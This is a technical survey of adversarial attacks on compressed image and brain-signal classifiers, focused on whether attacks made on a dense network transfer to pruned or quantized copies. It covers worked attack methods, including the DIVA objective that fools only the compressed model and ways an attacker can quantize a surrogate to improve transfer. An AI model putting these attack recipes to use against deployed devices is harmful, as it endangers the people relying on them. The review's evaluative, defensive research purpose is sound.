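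Under an L∞ budget, which lets the attacker change each input by up to ε, only the second error remains in this example. All the dense weights are positive, so the best attack on the dense model lowers every input by ε. The same attack reduces the pruned score by 5ε, the most any direct attack could achieve, because pruning left the signs of the surviving weights unchanged. However, lowering the first two inputs by ε/2 and raising the last two by ε reduces the pruned score by 2.5ε and leaves the dense score unchanged. Transferred attacks can therefore give a perfect estimate of the compressed model's robust accuracy even when some other perturbations fool only the compressed model.

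### Why attacks transfer

In the L2 example, the transferred attack achieved 3.22 / 3.61, or 89%, of the effect of the direct one. This is the cosine of the angle between the two sets of weights. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, show that a similar rule holds approximately for other models. Near a given input, they treat the loss as a straight slope, so a perturbation δ raises it by about δ · ∇ₓL. Under an L2 budget, the best perturbation follows the gradient of the model that the attacker used. Dividing the effect of the transferred attack by the effect of the direct one gives

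effect of transferred attack / effect of direct attack ≈ cos θ

where θ is the angle between the two models' gradients at that input. Demontis and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits and Android malware, with classifiers that ranged from logistic regression to small neural networks. Where the gradients were better aligned, transferred attacks came closer to the damage done by direct ones.

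A developer can compute the cosine without running an attack, but it measures only relative success. The absolute damage also depends on the size of the target's gradient. The linear approximation becomes less accurate as the budget grows or the loss becomes more curved.

The same geometry gives the effect of the perturbation that leaves the dense score unchanged. It is sin θ times the effect of the best direct attack. When the angle is small, the cosine stays close to 1 while the sine grows quickly. Rehman and Shafique measured gradient cosines for their brain-signal networks, and their figures for ShallowConvNet can be put into the formula:

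| Pair of models | Cosine | Effect of transferred attack, relative to direct | Effect possible with the dense score unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense and 8-bit ShallowConvNet | 0.996 | 99.6% | 9% |
| Dense and half-pruned ShallowConvNet | 0.901 | 90% | 43% |
| The linear example | 0.894 | 89% | 45% |

The last two columns give only rough estimates for the real networks, because they assume a straight slope and an L2 budget, whereas Rehman and Shafique used L∞. Still, an attack made on the dense model can work almost as well as a direct attack on a compressed model that has many failures the dense model doesn't share.

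*Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (2023) derives a lower bound on how often attacks transfer between two models, and the bound rises as their gradients become more similar. *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025) gives a guarantee that weakens as the source and target models become less alike. To use that guarantee, a developer would already need to know that compression had changed the model very little, which is much of what the transfer test is supposed to establish.

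In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) compared the boundaries between classes in different models. They trained pairs of neural networks on handwritten digits and moved each input in the direction of an attack on the first network. On average, the input had to move a distance of 1.64 to cross the first network's boundary, and the second network's boundary was 0.32 away from the first. A perturbation slightly longer than the minimum needed to fool the first network would therefore usually fool both.

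They also counted the perpendicular directions in which a perturbation could fool a network. For one pair of fully connected networks, they found an average of 44 such directions per input on the first network, and 25 of these also fooled the second. The two networks therefore shared many weaknesses but not all of them, and a transferred attack normally tries only one direction per input.

### What the inference assumes

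A developer who concludes from the transfer test that the two models are equally robust relies on four assumptions:

1. The models' gradients point in similar directions.
2. The attack pushes its examples well past the dense model's boundary.
3. Similar average accuracy means similar behaviour on each input.
4. The attacker doesn't have the compressed model.

The first assumption is plausible after light compression, but equal accuracy in the two models doesn't guarantee it. Tramèr and colleagues built a counterexample from images of 3s and 7s. They altered two central pixels to have opposite signs in every 3 and the same sign in every 7. A quadratic model can use that pattern because it multiplies pairs of pixels, but a linear model can't. Small perturbations could fool either model, but those that fooled one failed on the other. With the unaltered images, more than 60% had transferred.

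The counterexample is artificial, and a compressed model starts out as a copy of the dense one. Tramèr and colleagues also expect attacks on a model that uses every input feature to work on models that use only some of them, as the attack on the dense model mostly did in the linear example. Still, the counterexample shows that accurate but fragile models don't always share their adversarial examples.

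Whether the second assumption holds depends on the attack. On input A of the linear example, a perturbation of length 0.97 fools the dense model, but fooling the pruned one takes a length of 1.05 in the same direction. A minimum-distance attack such as DeepFool would stop once it fooled the dense model, too early to fool the pruned one. Demontis and colleagues recommend instead using the whole budget to make the attacked model as confident as possible in the wrong answer.

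A very large budget, like the one Vora and colleagues gave PGD, causes the opposite problem, because it can distort an image so much that any model would misclassify it. For this reason, *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* uses 4/255 in its main transfer test.

The third assumption can fail even when the averages come from direct attacks. The half-pruned and 8-bit versions of ShallowConvNet were both about 42% accurate under direct PGD, but the pruned version's gradients were much less similar to the dense model's than the 8-bit version's were. Nearly identical robust accuracy therefore did not mean that compression had left them equally close to the original.

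The fourth assumption is a decision about security. Carlini and colleagues advise designers to assume the attacker knows everything about the system except secrets that are hard to extract and easy to replace. The weights of a compressed model in a consumer device don't fit this exception well, because every buyer has a copy and the manufacturer would have to update every device to replace them.

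A change that makes a model more resistant to transferred attacks can also make it less resistant to an attacker who has access to it. In *Tuning for Two Adversaries*, Zimmer and Karame (2025) trained image classifiers with different learning rates, which set how far each training step moves the weights. Lower learning rates made the classifiers up to 64% more robust to transferred attacks. Higher learning rates made them up to 28% more robust to query-based attacks, in which the attacker sends inputs to the target model and uses its outputs to improve them.

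Their explanation is that a lower learning rate produces a model whose gradients change more abruptly from one input to the next. Attacks made on another model are then less likely to fool it, but attacks made directly on it need smaller perturbations. They did not study compression. However, pruning and quantization-aware training often include further training, so a developer who used the transfer test to choose the settings for that training could end up with a compressed model that is easier to attack directly.

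## How well do attacks carry over from the original to the compressed model?

In experiments that ran both kinds of attack on a compressed model, the transferred attack overstated the model's accuracy by anywhere from 0.2 to more than 60 percentage points. The smallest gaps came from PGD attacks on 8-bit copies of a trained dense network. Large gaps appeared in networks trained with four bits or fewer, and also in 8-bit copies when the attack stopped close to the dense model's decision boundary. Quantization shift and gradient misalignment can both weaken a transferred attack.

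### Quantization shift

Quantization shift happens when rounding changes the size of the disturbance that an attack causes inside a network. If an attack raises an activation from 0.52 to 0.54 and the compressed model rounds to multiples of 0.1, both values become 0.5 and this part of the disturbance disappears.

Rounding the weights can also cancel an attack's effect. Suppose a unit has the weights 0.52 and 0.48, and the attack raises its first input by 0.1 and lowers its second by 0.1. The original unit's output rises by 0.004. If both weights round to 0.5, the output stays the same. Bernhard, Moellic and Dutertre (2019) use a similar toy example in *Impact of Low-bitwidth Quantization on the Adversarial Robustness for Embedded Neural Networks* to explain why attacks failed to transfer.

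Rounding can also strengthen an attack, since a rise from 0.54 to 0.56 becomes a rise from 0.5 to 0.6. If the clean values fall at random between the levels, the strengthening and weakening balance on average, because a change of 0.02 becomes 0.1 one time in five and disappears otherwise. If a unit adds up 1,000 activations, each raised by 0.02, the sum grows by 20 without rounding and by about 20 with it, with a standard deviation of 1.3. If the unit adds up only ten, the sum grows by 0.2 without rounding, but rounding removes the whole increase about one time in nine.

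Quantization shift should therefore matter most when the grid is coarse and the perturbation is small and affects few activations. It also matters when the clean values lie exactly on the grid, as the pixels of an ordinary 8-bit image can, because rounding then removes any change smaller than half a level and nothing offsets the loss.

### Gradient misalignment

An attack made on the dense model follows that model's gradient. If compression changes the gradient's direction, the attack points partly in the wrong direction. For example, rounding a linear model's weights of (0.9, 0.4, −0.4, 0.3) to multiples of 0.5 gives (1, 0.5, −0.5, 0.5), which has a cosine of 0.99 with the original weights. Rounding to whole numbers gives (1, 0, 0, 0), and the cosine falls to 0.81. Under an L2 budget, the transferred attack would be about 1% weaker than an attack made on the compressed model in the first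 case and 19% weaker in the second.

The gradient of a deep network can turn further, because it depends on which units are active. Many networks use units that output zero whenever their input is negative, and the gradient doesn't pass through those units while their input is negative. If a unit's input is 0.03 in the dense model and rounding in an earlier layer pushes it below zero, every path through that unit drops out of the gradient. Retraining can also turn the gradient, because it changes the weights.

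Yang and colleagues attribute the misalignment to the straight-through estimator, a slope that stands in for the flat steps of a quantized network. If they are right, part of the misalignment is only a measurement problem. A transferred attack uses only the dense model's gradient, so an error in the compressed model's estimated gradient lowers the measured cosine without weakening the attack.

### Transfer efficiency

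To compare transferred and direct attacks, Rehman and Shafique define transfer efficiency as

(clean accuracy − accuracy under transferred attack) / (clean accuracy − accuracy under direct attack)

An efficiency of 1 means that the transferred attack does as much damage as the direct one. Rearranging the formula gives the error of the transfer test:

overstatement = (1 − transfer efficiency) · (clean accuracy − accuracy under direct attack)

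After half of EEGNet's weights were pruned, the direct attack lowered the pruned network's accuracy from 58.38% to 23.60%, a drop of 34.8 points. The transferred attack had a reported efficiency of 0.963, meaning it achieved 96.3% of that drop, and it left the network about 24.9% accurate. The transfer test therefore overstates the pruned network's robust accuracy by 1.3 points. For the 8-bit version, the efficiency was 0.994 and the overstatement is 0.2 points.

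The gradient cosines were in the same order: 0.921 for the half-pruned network and 0.998 for the 8-bit one. After half the weights were pruned, transferred attacks were weaker than direct ones for all nine people whose brain signals Rehman and Shafique used. But within each kind of compression, the cosine did not reliably predict which people's networks had lower efficiency, and the researchers don't claim that gradient misalignment caused the loss.

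Transfer efficiency was lower for ShallowConvNet, at 0.897 after pruning and 0.979 at 8 bits. EEGNet's accuracy under attack was already no better than guessing, which pushes the measure towards 1.

### Networks with one to four bits

Bernhard and colleagues found much weaker transfer in 2019. They trained classifiers at full precision and with 1, 2, 3 and 4 bits, on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs. They rounded only the weights in some of the quantized networks, and both the weights and activations in the others. The full-precision networks were 89% accurate on CIFAR-10 and 96% on SVHN, and most of the quantized ones came within two points of that. The exceptions were the networks with both weights and activations at 1 bit, which were 79% accurate on CIFAR-10 and 89% on SVHN.

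FGSM and the basic iterative method (BIM) had a budget of 0.03, as did SPSA, which estimates the slope from the model's outputs at randomly altered inputs and so needs no gradient. The Carlini-Wagner attack had no fixed budget. These are the accuracies, in percent, of the networks with 4-bit weights and activations:

| Attack | CIFAR-10, direct | CIFAR-10, transferred | SVHN, direct | SVHN, transferred |
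|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 18 | 40 | 40 | 53 |
| BIM | 6 | 26 | 10 | 53 |
| SPSA | 0 | 23 | 4 | 43 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 5 | 32 | 2 | 23 |

For BIM, these figures give a transfer efficiency of about 0.76 on CIFAR-10 and 0.49 on SVHN. A developer who relied on the transfer test would have overstated robust accuracy by 20 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 43 on SVHN.

The researchers tried several confidence settings for the transferred Carlini-Wagner attack and reported the best result. They conclude that this attack transfers better than the others. It clearly did on SVHN, but it changed some pixel values by as much as 0.11, while the others were limited to 0.03. On CIFAR-10, it did no better than BIM or SPSA against the 4-bit network.

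The direct attacks gave little sign that quantization protects a network. BIM left the full-precision CIFAR-10 network 7% accurate and the versions with 2- to 4-bit weights and activations 6% to 11% accurate. The fully 1-bit version looked much stronger under BIM, with 66% accuracy, but fell to 16% under SPSA and 11% under Carlini-Wagner. ZOO, which is gradient-free like SPSA, compares the model's outputs at two nearby inputs. It always fooled the CIFAR-10 networks in which only the weights were rounded, but left those with rounded activations 56% to 83% accurate. Bernhard and colleagues explain this by gradient masking: two nearby inputs often produce the same rounded activations, so ZOO measures no slope.

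The 1-bit network also shows that transfer efficiency is only useful when the direct attack is strong. The network was still 66% accurate under a direct BIM attack and 64% accurate under a transferred one. This gives an efficiency of 1.15, which looks like perfect transfer even though both attacks mostly failed. With SPSA, the efficiency is 0.24.

### Did rounding cause the poor transfer?

Bernhard and colleagues blame both quantization shift and gradient misalignment for the poor transfer. Their figures allow a partial check, because they ran the same transferred attacks on networks with and without rounded activations. These are the accuracies, in percent, under BIM examples from the full-precision network:

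| Bits | CIFAR-10, weights only | CIFAR-10, weights and activations | SVHN, weights only | SVHN, weights and activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28 | 64 | 50 | 71 |
| 2 | 33 | 32 | 55 | 54 |
| 3 | 29 | 38 | 57 | 55 |
| 4 | 27 | 26 | 54 | 53 |

Rounding the activations made a large difference at 1 bit, but almost none at 2 or 4 bits. The number of bits in the weights hardly mattered. Transferred examples fooled a network with 1-bit weights about as easily as one with 4-bit weights, which suggests that coarse weights are not the main obstacle to transfer.

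A likelier explanation is that Bernhard and colleagues quantized these networks during training instead of copying and rounding the finished full-precision one, so they may have shared little with it beyond the architecture and the data. Zhao and colleagues' control experiment suggests that attacks transfer less well between separately trained networks. If that happened here, we can infer little from these results about the usual transfer test, in which the compressed model starts as a copy of the dense one.

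The gradients of the full-precision and quantized networks had cosines close to zero, which fits this explanation. A cosine near zero means that a small step along one model's gradient barely changes the other model's loss. Yet BIM examples made on the full-precision network lowered the 4-bit network's accuracy from 88% to 26%. BIM takes 100 steps and recomputes the gradient at each one, so it may find a direction that works on both models even when their gradients at the starting image look unrelated. A low cosine on clean images is therefore weak evidence that an attack won't transfer.

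### Retraining and the number of bits

Yang and colleagues tested the claim that attacks transfer poorly on ImageNet, using networks they had compressed with quantization-aware training. Their attack resembles PGD but adds momentum, so each step partly continues in the direction of earlier ones. The budget was 16/255, about twice what Bernhard and colleagues allowed. The table gives the percentage of attacks that fooled each version of the same architecture.

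| Attack computed on | 32-bit | 8-bit | 5-bit | 4-bit | 3-bit | 2-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit ResNet-18 | 100.0 | 99.0 | 90.3 | 88.4 | 88.3 | 85.4 |
| 2-bit ResNet-18 | 91.8 | 92.1 | 99.2 | 99.7 | 99.8 | 100.0 |
| 32-bit ResNet-34 | 100.0 | 99.2 | 78.8 | 79.6 | 79.6 | 76.7 |
| 2-bit ResNet-34 | 87.3 | 89.0 | 98.1 | 99.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

At 8 bits, almost every attack made on the 32-bit network still worked. The success rate fell between 8 and 5 bits, then changed little down to 2. Attacks made on the 2-bit ResNet-34 fooled the 5-bit version 98.1% of the time, while those made on the 32-bit version fooled it only 78.8% of the time. Rounding alone doesn't easily explain these results. A 5-bit grid has 32 levels and a 2-bit grid has four, so rounding should leave the 5-bit network much closer to the 32-bit one than to the 2-bit one.

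The networks fall into two groups that behave differently, one with 2 to 5 bits and the other with 8 and 32 bits. Differences in training could cause this split, since quantization-aware training changes the underlying weights as well as the quantization grid.

*Breaking the Limits of Quantization-Aware Defenses* also reports a large gap between networks retrained for quantization and those only quantized after training. Under 20 steps of PGD with a perturbation budget of 0.015, the full-precision network was 8.0% accurate, the network quantized after training 15.5%, and the network with quantization-aware training 58.6%. It is unclear from the paper whether the attacks were made directly on each network or transferred from the full-precision one. Retraining accounts for most of the difference if they were transferred, but gradient masking might account for it if they were direct.

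However, retraining doesn't always reduce transfer. When Rehman and Shafique fine-tuned their 8-bit EEGNet with quantization-aware training, its transfer efficiency was 0.995 and its gradient cosine 0.998, about the same as without fine-tuning. They started from the dense network's weights, and 8-bit quantization leaves little error for further training to correct, whereas a 2-bit network has to change much more to recover its accuracy.

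The effects of low precision and retraining are hard to separate, because networks with very few bits usually need retraining to be accurate. A cleaner experiment would fine-tune two copies of one dense network for the same length of time, one at full precision and one at 4 bits, and test both on adversarial examples made on the original dense network. If the full-precision copy resisted them about as well as the 4-bit copy, retraining would be the cause.

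### Attackers can improve the transfer

An attacker who has only the dense model could quantize it before generating attacks. Yang and colleagues found that a 2-bit network is often a better source of attacks than a 32-bit one when the target has a different architecture. Attacks from the 2-bit ResNet-34 fooled the various versions of ResNet-18 93.5% of the time on average, compared with 85.7% for attacks from the 32-bit ResNet-34. When ResNet-18 was the source and ResNet-34 the target, the averages were 83.0% for the 2-bit source and 79.2% for the 32-bit source, although the 32-bit source did slightly better against the 32-bit and 8-bit targets.

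Their own method, the quantization aware attack, starts from a 2-bit network and fine-tunes it to minimise

L(f₃₂(x), y) + L(f₂(x), y)

where f₃₂ is the network with full-precision activations and f₂ is the same network with 2-bit activations. The weights stay at 2 bits in both. The fine-tuning takes one pass through the training data and alternates between the two versions. The attack then alternates between them too, which favours perturbations that work with and without rounded activations.

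On CIFAR-10, the method raised the success rate of PGD attacks from a ResNet-20 source from 72.9% to 92.1% against a 4-bit ResNet-20, and from 62.5% to 90.3% against a 2-bit version. Anyone who can download a dense model and has suitable training data can quantize and fine-tune it in this way. A developer who tests only the dense model with ordinary PGD may therefore overestimate the compressed model's accuracy under attack, even when attackers never see the compressed version.

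Yang and colleagues believe that their method works by reducing both quantization shift and gradient misalignment. To measure the shift, they calculated how much an attack changes the features in each layer, relative to the size of the clean features:

‖f_k(x′) − f_k(x)‖ / ‖f_k(x)‖

Here f_k is the output of layer k, x is the clean image and x′ is the adversarial one. Attacks from the full-precision network changed the features of low-bit targets much less than direct attacks did, and the new method reduced this difference. But an attack that pushes in the wrong direction would also change the features less, so this measurement can't distinguish the two explanations.

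The evidence on gradient misalignment is weak. The average cosine similarity between the gradients of the ResNet-34 source model and those of 16 target models rose only from 0.118 to 0.125. With the momentum attack, average success against seven ordinary full-precision ImageNet networks rose from 58.2% to 79.1%. Such a small change in cosine similarity is unlikely to explain a gain of 21 percentage points.

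### Eight-bit networks on microcontrollers

Costa and Pinto (2024), in *David and Goliath*, tested three image classifiers for microcontrollers, the small, cheap processors in sensors and household devices. One recognises the ten classes of CIFAR-10, one detects whether a person is in the picture, and one identifies diseases of coffee plants. They rounded the weights and activations to 16 or 8 bits after training, so retraining can't explain their results. Accuracy on clean images barely changed. The CIFAR-10 network went from 88.3% to 88.2% at 16 bits and 87.5% at 8 bits.

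Whether attacks made on the dense network still worked on the compressed one depended mostly on the attack. AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks that includes two versions of Auto-PGD, transferred almost perfectly. DeepFool and the L2 version of Carlini-Wagner, which both look for the smallest change that works, did not. Neither did GeoDA, which uses only the predicted labels to find a nearby point on the boundary between two classes. The table gives accuracies on CIFAR-10 in percent. Its second column shows the total change that Costa and Pinto report, divided by the 3,072 numbers in each image.

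| Attack | Average change per number | Dense | 16-bit | 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner, L2 | 0.0010 | 0.0 | 34.2 | 75.7 |
| DeepFool | 0.0010 | 6.6 | 46.1 | 78.4 |
| AutoAttack | 0.0030 | 7.1 | 8.0 | 9.8 |
| Carlini-Wagner, L∞ | 0.0044 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 5.6 |
| GeoDA | 0.0120 | 11.0 | 66.3 | 66.2 |

Some of the small perturbations probably disappeared before reaching the first layer, because Costa and Pinto rounded each adversarial image to the precision of the network they were testing. On a scale from 0 to 1, the levels of an 8-bit image are about 0.0039 apart. If the network uses the same levels for its input, rounding removes any change smaller than about 0.0020. The average change made by DeepFool and the L2 Carlini-Wagner attack is half that.

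The PGD results fit this account. As the researchers increased the perturbation on the CIFAR-10 and coffee images, the 16-bit networks lost accuracy along with the dense ones. The 8-bit networks lost accuracy only after the perturbation passed a threshold.

16-bit rounding is too fine for lost pixel changes to explain the results in the 16-bit column. DeepFool and the L2 Carlini-Wagner attack probably transfer poorly there because they barely cross the dense model's boundary. GeoDA makes by far the largest changes in the table but also transfers badly, because it too ends close to the boundary. A larger perturbation helps an attack transfer only if it also moves the image well into the wrong class.

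Costa and Pinto also attribute the poor transfer to gradient misalignment. The cosine between the dense and quantized models' gradients was 0.00 for the CIFAR-10 network and the person detector, and 0.99 for the coffee network. Despite this difference, attacks transferred about as well to the person detector as to the coffee network. AutoAttack examples made on the dense models reduced accuracy to 2.2% on the 8-bit person detector and 9.5% on the 8-bit coffee network. L2 Carlini-Wagner examples reduced it to 50.5% and 46.2%, respectively.

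A cosine of zero at 16 bits is especially hard to believe for CIFAR-10, where PGD worked equally well on the dense and 16-bit networks. The researchers had to convert the quantized networks back to floating point to get the gradients, and that conversion may have gone wrong.

Costa and Pinto couldn't run gradient attacks directly on the quantized networks, so they used attacks that need only the network's outputs. One of these, the Square Attack, adds random coloured squares to an image and keeps those that push the network towards a wrong answer. The 8-bit CIFAR-10 network was still 82.3% accurate when the L∞ version of this attack was run on it directly, but only 29.9% accurate on attack images made on the dense network. The transfer efficiency would be about 11, which again means only that the direct attack was weak. Costa and Pinto attribute this to gradient masking.

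Two other attacks did far more damage when made directly on the compressed network than when transferred from the original. The 8-bit CIFAR-10 network was 13.0% accurate under direct GeoDA and 66.2% accurate under the transferred version. For the Boundary Attack, the figures were 6.5% and 69.7%. This attack starts from random noise and moves towards the original image while keeping the label wrong. The transferred versions therefore overstated the network's accuracy under direct attack by 53 and 63 points. But neither attack has a fixed limit on how much it can change an image, and the direct versions changed the images about 2.7 and 7.5 times as much as the transferred ones, so part of each gap may come from the size of the change.

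### A different result from *Breaking TinyML*

*Breaking TinyML* (2026) presents its findings as contradicting the poor transfer in *David and Goliath*. It tests FGSM and PGD attacks with a budget of 8/255 on the CIFAR-10 and person-detection tasks from the same industry benchmark. On CIFAR-10, the 8-bit network was 38.0% accurate under PGD and 50.0% under FGSM, compared with 40.2% and 51.1% for the full-precision network. On person detection, the 8-bit network was slightly more accurate than the full-precision one under PGD (75.7% against 74.4%) and slightly less accurate under FGSM (73.4% against 75.5%).

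The researchers made these attacks on surrogate networks rather than on the dense original. They assumed an attacker who can feed images to a device and see only the labels it chooses. They ran 50,000 images through the 8-bit network, recorded its labels and trained a full-precision surrogate to reproduce them. On CIFAR-10, the surrogate agreed with the 8-bit network on about 83% of images. They built a separate surrogate for the full-precision network in the same way.

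The experiment therefore shows that 8-bit rounding gave almost no protection against attacks made on a surrogate. We can't tell from it how far the transfer test would overstate the 8-bit network's accuracy, because it didn't include attacks made on the dense original or direct attacks with the same budget.

The two studies also disagree less than they seem to. FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack all try to make the model as wrong as possible within the budget, and Costa and Pinto's AutoAttack examples also worked almost equally well on the dense and 8-bit networks. The poor transfer in their results comes largely from attacks that stop near the decision boundary, and *Breaking TinyML* did not transfer attacks of that kind.

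The dense original also seems to be a much better source of attacks than a surrogate. AutoAttack examples made on the original cut the 8-bit CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 9.8%, with an average change of 0.003 per number. PGD examples made on the surrogate cut a similar network's accuracy only to 38.0%, with a budget of about 0.031. The attacks differ, so this isn't a clean comparison, but the result is what we would expect if a compressed model inherits many of its weaknesses from the original.

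### Visible patches

Adversarial patches can completely change the pixels they cover, so the perturbation is far too large for rounding to remove. In *Exploring the Robustness and Transferability of Patch-Based Adversarial Attacks*, Guesmi, Ouni and Shafique (2024) made patches using 32-bit networks and applied them to quantized versions of the same networks. On CIFAR-10, a 6-by-6-pixel patch fooled the 32-bit ResNet-20 87.2% of the time, the 8-bit version 83.7% and the 2-bit version 74.2%.

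The patches transferred this well even though the gradients were poorly aligned. Guesmi and colleagues measured a cosine of only 0.28 between the gradients of the 32-bit and 8-bit networks under patch attacks, and 0.13 at 5 bits. They found lower cosines for PGD, and suggest that patches survive quantization partly because their gradients are better aligned.

On ImageNet, however, patches lost much more of their effect. At 8 bits, their success rate fell from 89.1% to 60.1% against Inception-v3 and from 91.8% to 62.1% against Swin-S, a transformer that the researchers quantized without retraining. This is the clearest case in these studies of 8-bit rounding alone weakening a strong attack, and neither the size of the perturbation nor retraining explains the drop.

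Transfer also depended on the type of patch. *Breaking the Limits of Quantization-Aware Defenses* compares two patch attacks on a 32-bit VGG-16 and an 8-bit version that sets its grid while it runs. LAVAN's success rate fell from 87.2% on the 32-bit network to 71.6% on the 8-bit version, while GAP's fell from 95.8% to 41.8%. A developer who chose the attack that was more successful on the 32-bit network would therefore have picked the one that transferred worse.

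## Can an input fool the compressed model while the original stays right?

An input can fool the compressed model while the original stays right. The two models already disagree on some ordinary images, and Hao and colleagues built the differential evasive attack (DIVA) to find small changes that make them disagree on others. On 8-bit image classifiers with no defence, DIVA made the compressed model misclassify at least 92% of the test images while the original still classified them correctly.

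### Disagreement on ordinary images

Hao and colleagues compared three dense ImageNet classifiers with 8-bit versions that they made by quantization-aware training. They used 30,000 photographs without any attack.

| Network | Dense accuracy | 8-bit accuracy | Only the 8-bit version wrong | Only the dense version wrong | Images where one is right and one wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 72.1% | 70.1% | 1,510 | 925 | 8.1% |
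| MobileNet | 69.1% | 67.4% | 1,199 | 677 | 6.3% |
| DenseNet121 | 73.5% | 71.0% | 1,567 | 816 | 7.9% |

The 8-bit version of ResNet50 misclassified 1,510 images that the original got right, but it also got 925 right that the original had misclassified. Because these gains offset most of the losses, accuracy fell by only 2.0 points, although the two versions differed in correctness on about four times that share of the images.

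Rounding may correct so many mistakes because wrong answers are easier to change than right ones. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) gives this explanation for a similar pattern in quantized language models. A wrong answer tends to have a small lead over the runner-up, so a slight disturbance changes it more easily. The figures for ResNet50 fit this explanation, since the 8-bit version corrected 11% of the dense model's mistakes and spoiled 7% of its right answers. It still spoiled more answers than it corrected because the dense model had far more right answers than mistakes.

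This kind of disagreement can occur without retraining. In *One Checkpoint, Four Converters*, Rane (2026) used ONNX Runtime, a program for running neural networks, to round a trained ResNet50 to 8 bits. Accuracy on 7,854 photographs fell by only 0.15 percentage points, but the predicted label changed on 4.07% of them, or about 320. Of these, 114 went from right to wrong, 102 from wrong to right, and the remaining hundred or so from one wrong label to another. All 34 conversions that kept strict 32-bit precision reproduced every label, so the changes came from the rounding, not the conversion software.

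Hao and colleagues counted a disagreement only when one model was right and the other wrong. Counted this way, Rane's two models disagreed on 2.8% of images and Hao's on 8.1%. The two studies used different photographs, but retraining may also have contributed to the gap. Hao and colleagues found that more than two passes of quantization-aware training did not improve accuracy further and made the two models disagree more.

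Most of these disagreements are near ties. In one of Rane's examples, the dense ResNet50 gave "golden retriever" a probability of 0.14 and "cocker spaniel" 0.12, while an 8-bit version gave them 0.12 and 0.16. On DeiT tiny, a small transformer, 84% of the changed labels were in the 10% of images where the dense model's top label had the smallest lead. *Characterizing and Understanding the Behavior of Quantized Models for Reliable Deployment* (2022) also found that models were usually uncertain about the inputs they disagreed on. The exceptions, where the original was confident, all came from 8-bit models made with TensorFlow Lite, Google's software for running networks on phones and other small devices.

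Which images fool only the compressed model also depends on how the developer quantizes. Rane made two 8-bit versions of ResNet50 with the same settings but different calibration images, and they gave different predictions for 3.44% of the photographs.

### How DIVA finds its examples

DIVA changes an image x with true label y to make this quantity as large as possible:

p_dense(x, y) − c · p_comp(x, y)

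p_dense and p_comp are the probabilities that the dense and compressed models assign to the true label. The first term rewards the attacker for keeping the dense model right, and the second for making the compressed model wrong. The setting c controls how much the second goal counts.

One of the study's examples is a photograph of a pineapple. Before the attack, the dense ResNet50 gave "pineapple" a probability of 100.0% and the 8-bit version gave it 98.5%, so the objective with c = 1 was 0.015. After the attack, the dense model still gave "pineapple" 76.1%, but the 8-bit version gave 79.2% to "cairn", a pile of stones, leaving at most 20.8% for "pineapple". The objective rose to at least 0.55. An ordinary near tie can't explain this disagreement, because both models were almost certain of the right label before the attack.

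DIVA increases the objective with the same steps as projected gradient descent (PGD):

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ[p_dense(xₜ, y) − c · p_comp(xₜ, y)]))

As before, α is the step size and Π keeps the changes to the image within the allowed budget. Each DIVA step needs a gradient from both models, but Hao and colleagues measured about one second per step for DIVA and for ordinary PGD.

A large c makes DIVA resemble an ordinary attack on the compressed model, while a small c preserves the dense model's answer. The exact value mattered little on undefended 8-bit networks, where the success rate stayed fairly high for every c tested between 0.001 and 1. The best value was 10 for one network, 1 for another and 0.1 for the third. The default was 1 because it gave the highest average.

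### Results on 8-bit classifiers

Hao and colleagues ran DIVA on 3,000 ImageNet photographs, about three from each class. They kept only images that all the relevant models classified correctly, so no failure could be a disagreement that existed before the attack. The attack started from the unaltered image and took 20 steps of 1/255, with a total budget of 8/255 under the L∞ norm. For comparison, they ran ordinary PGD directly on the compressed model with the same settings.

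DIVA fooled the compressed model but not the original on 92.3% to 97% of images, depending on the network. Ordinary PGD did this on 30.2% to 50.9%. On ResNet50, PGD stopped improving after seven steps, at 40.8%, while DIVA reached 96.9% by the eleventh. Averaged over the three networks, PGD fooled only the compressed model on 40.6% of images, compared with 39.4% and 25.5% for two other ordinary attacks, PGD with momentum and Carlini-Wagner.

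The attacks also widened the gap between the two models' probabilities for the true label. The gap averaged 7.9 percentage points on unaltered images, between 18.6 and 25 with PGD, and between 56.6 and 72.4 with DIVA. In a stricter test, Hao and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the compressed model's wrong label wasn't among the dense model's five most likely labels. By this measure, DIVA succeeded 2.6 to 4.2 times as often as PGD.

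Protecting the dense model's answer cost the attacker little. This table shows how often each attack fooled the compressed model, whatever it did to the dense one:

| Network | PGD | DIVA | Cost in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 98.7% | 97.0% | 1.7 |
| MobileNet | 98.7% | 95.1% | 3.6 |
| DenseNet121 | 98.4% | 96.7% | 1.7 |

Setting c to 10 let DIVA fool the compressed MobileNet even more often, 98% of the time, but the dense model was then right less often on average.

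Keeping the dense model right makes the attack only a little harder, which is less surprising when the budget is compared with what the attack needs. Undefended classifiers often fail under perturbations much smaller than 8/255. If 1/255 is enough to fool a compressed model, an attacker with a budget of 8/255 can give up most of the attack's effect to keep the dense model right and still succeed. The earlier estimates from gradient cosines showed that a perturbation can leave the dense model's score unchanged and still affect the compressed model, even when the two gradients are almost parallel. With a large budget, a small difference between the models can therefore be enough to fool only the compressed one.

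### What the PGD comparison measures

Developers can find compressed-only failures without a special attack, by attacking the compressed model directly and then running the finished examples on the dense model. PGD fooled the 8-bit ResNet50 on 98.7% of the images, and the dense model was still right on 40.8%, so about two in five successful direct attacks fooled only the compressed model.

This comparison doesn't evaluate the transfer test, though, because Hao and colleagues computed their PGD examples on the compressed model, not the original. They didn't report how the compressed networks performed on attacks made on the originals, so we can't tell from this study how many compressed-only failures the transfer test would have found by accident, or how much it would have overstated robust accuracy.

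The study also doesn't show that the 8-bit networks were less robust overall. Direct PGD fooled them on more than 98% of the images, but undefended dense networks usually do about as badly. A developer who concluded from the transfer test that the two models were equally robust might well have been right, but would still have missed that an attacker can choose which one fails, as on input B of the earlier linear example.

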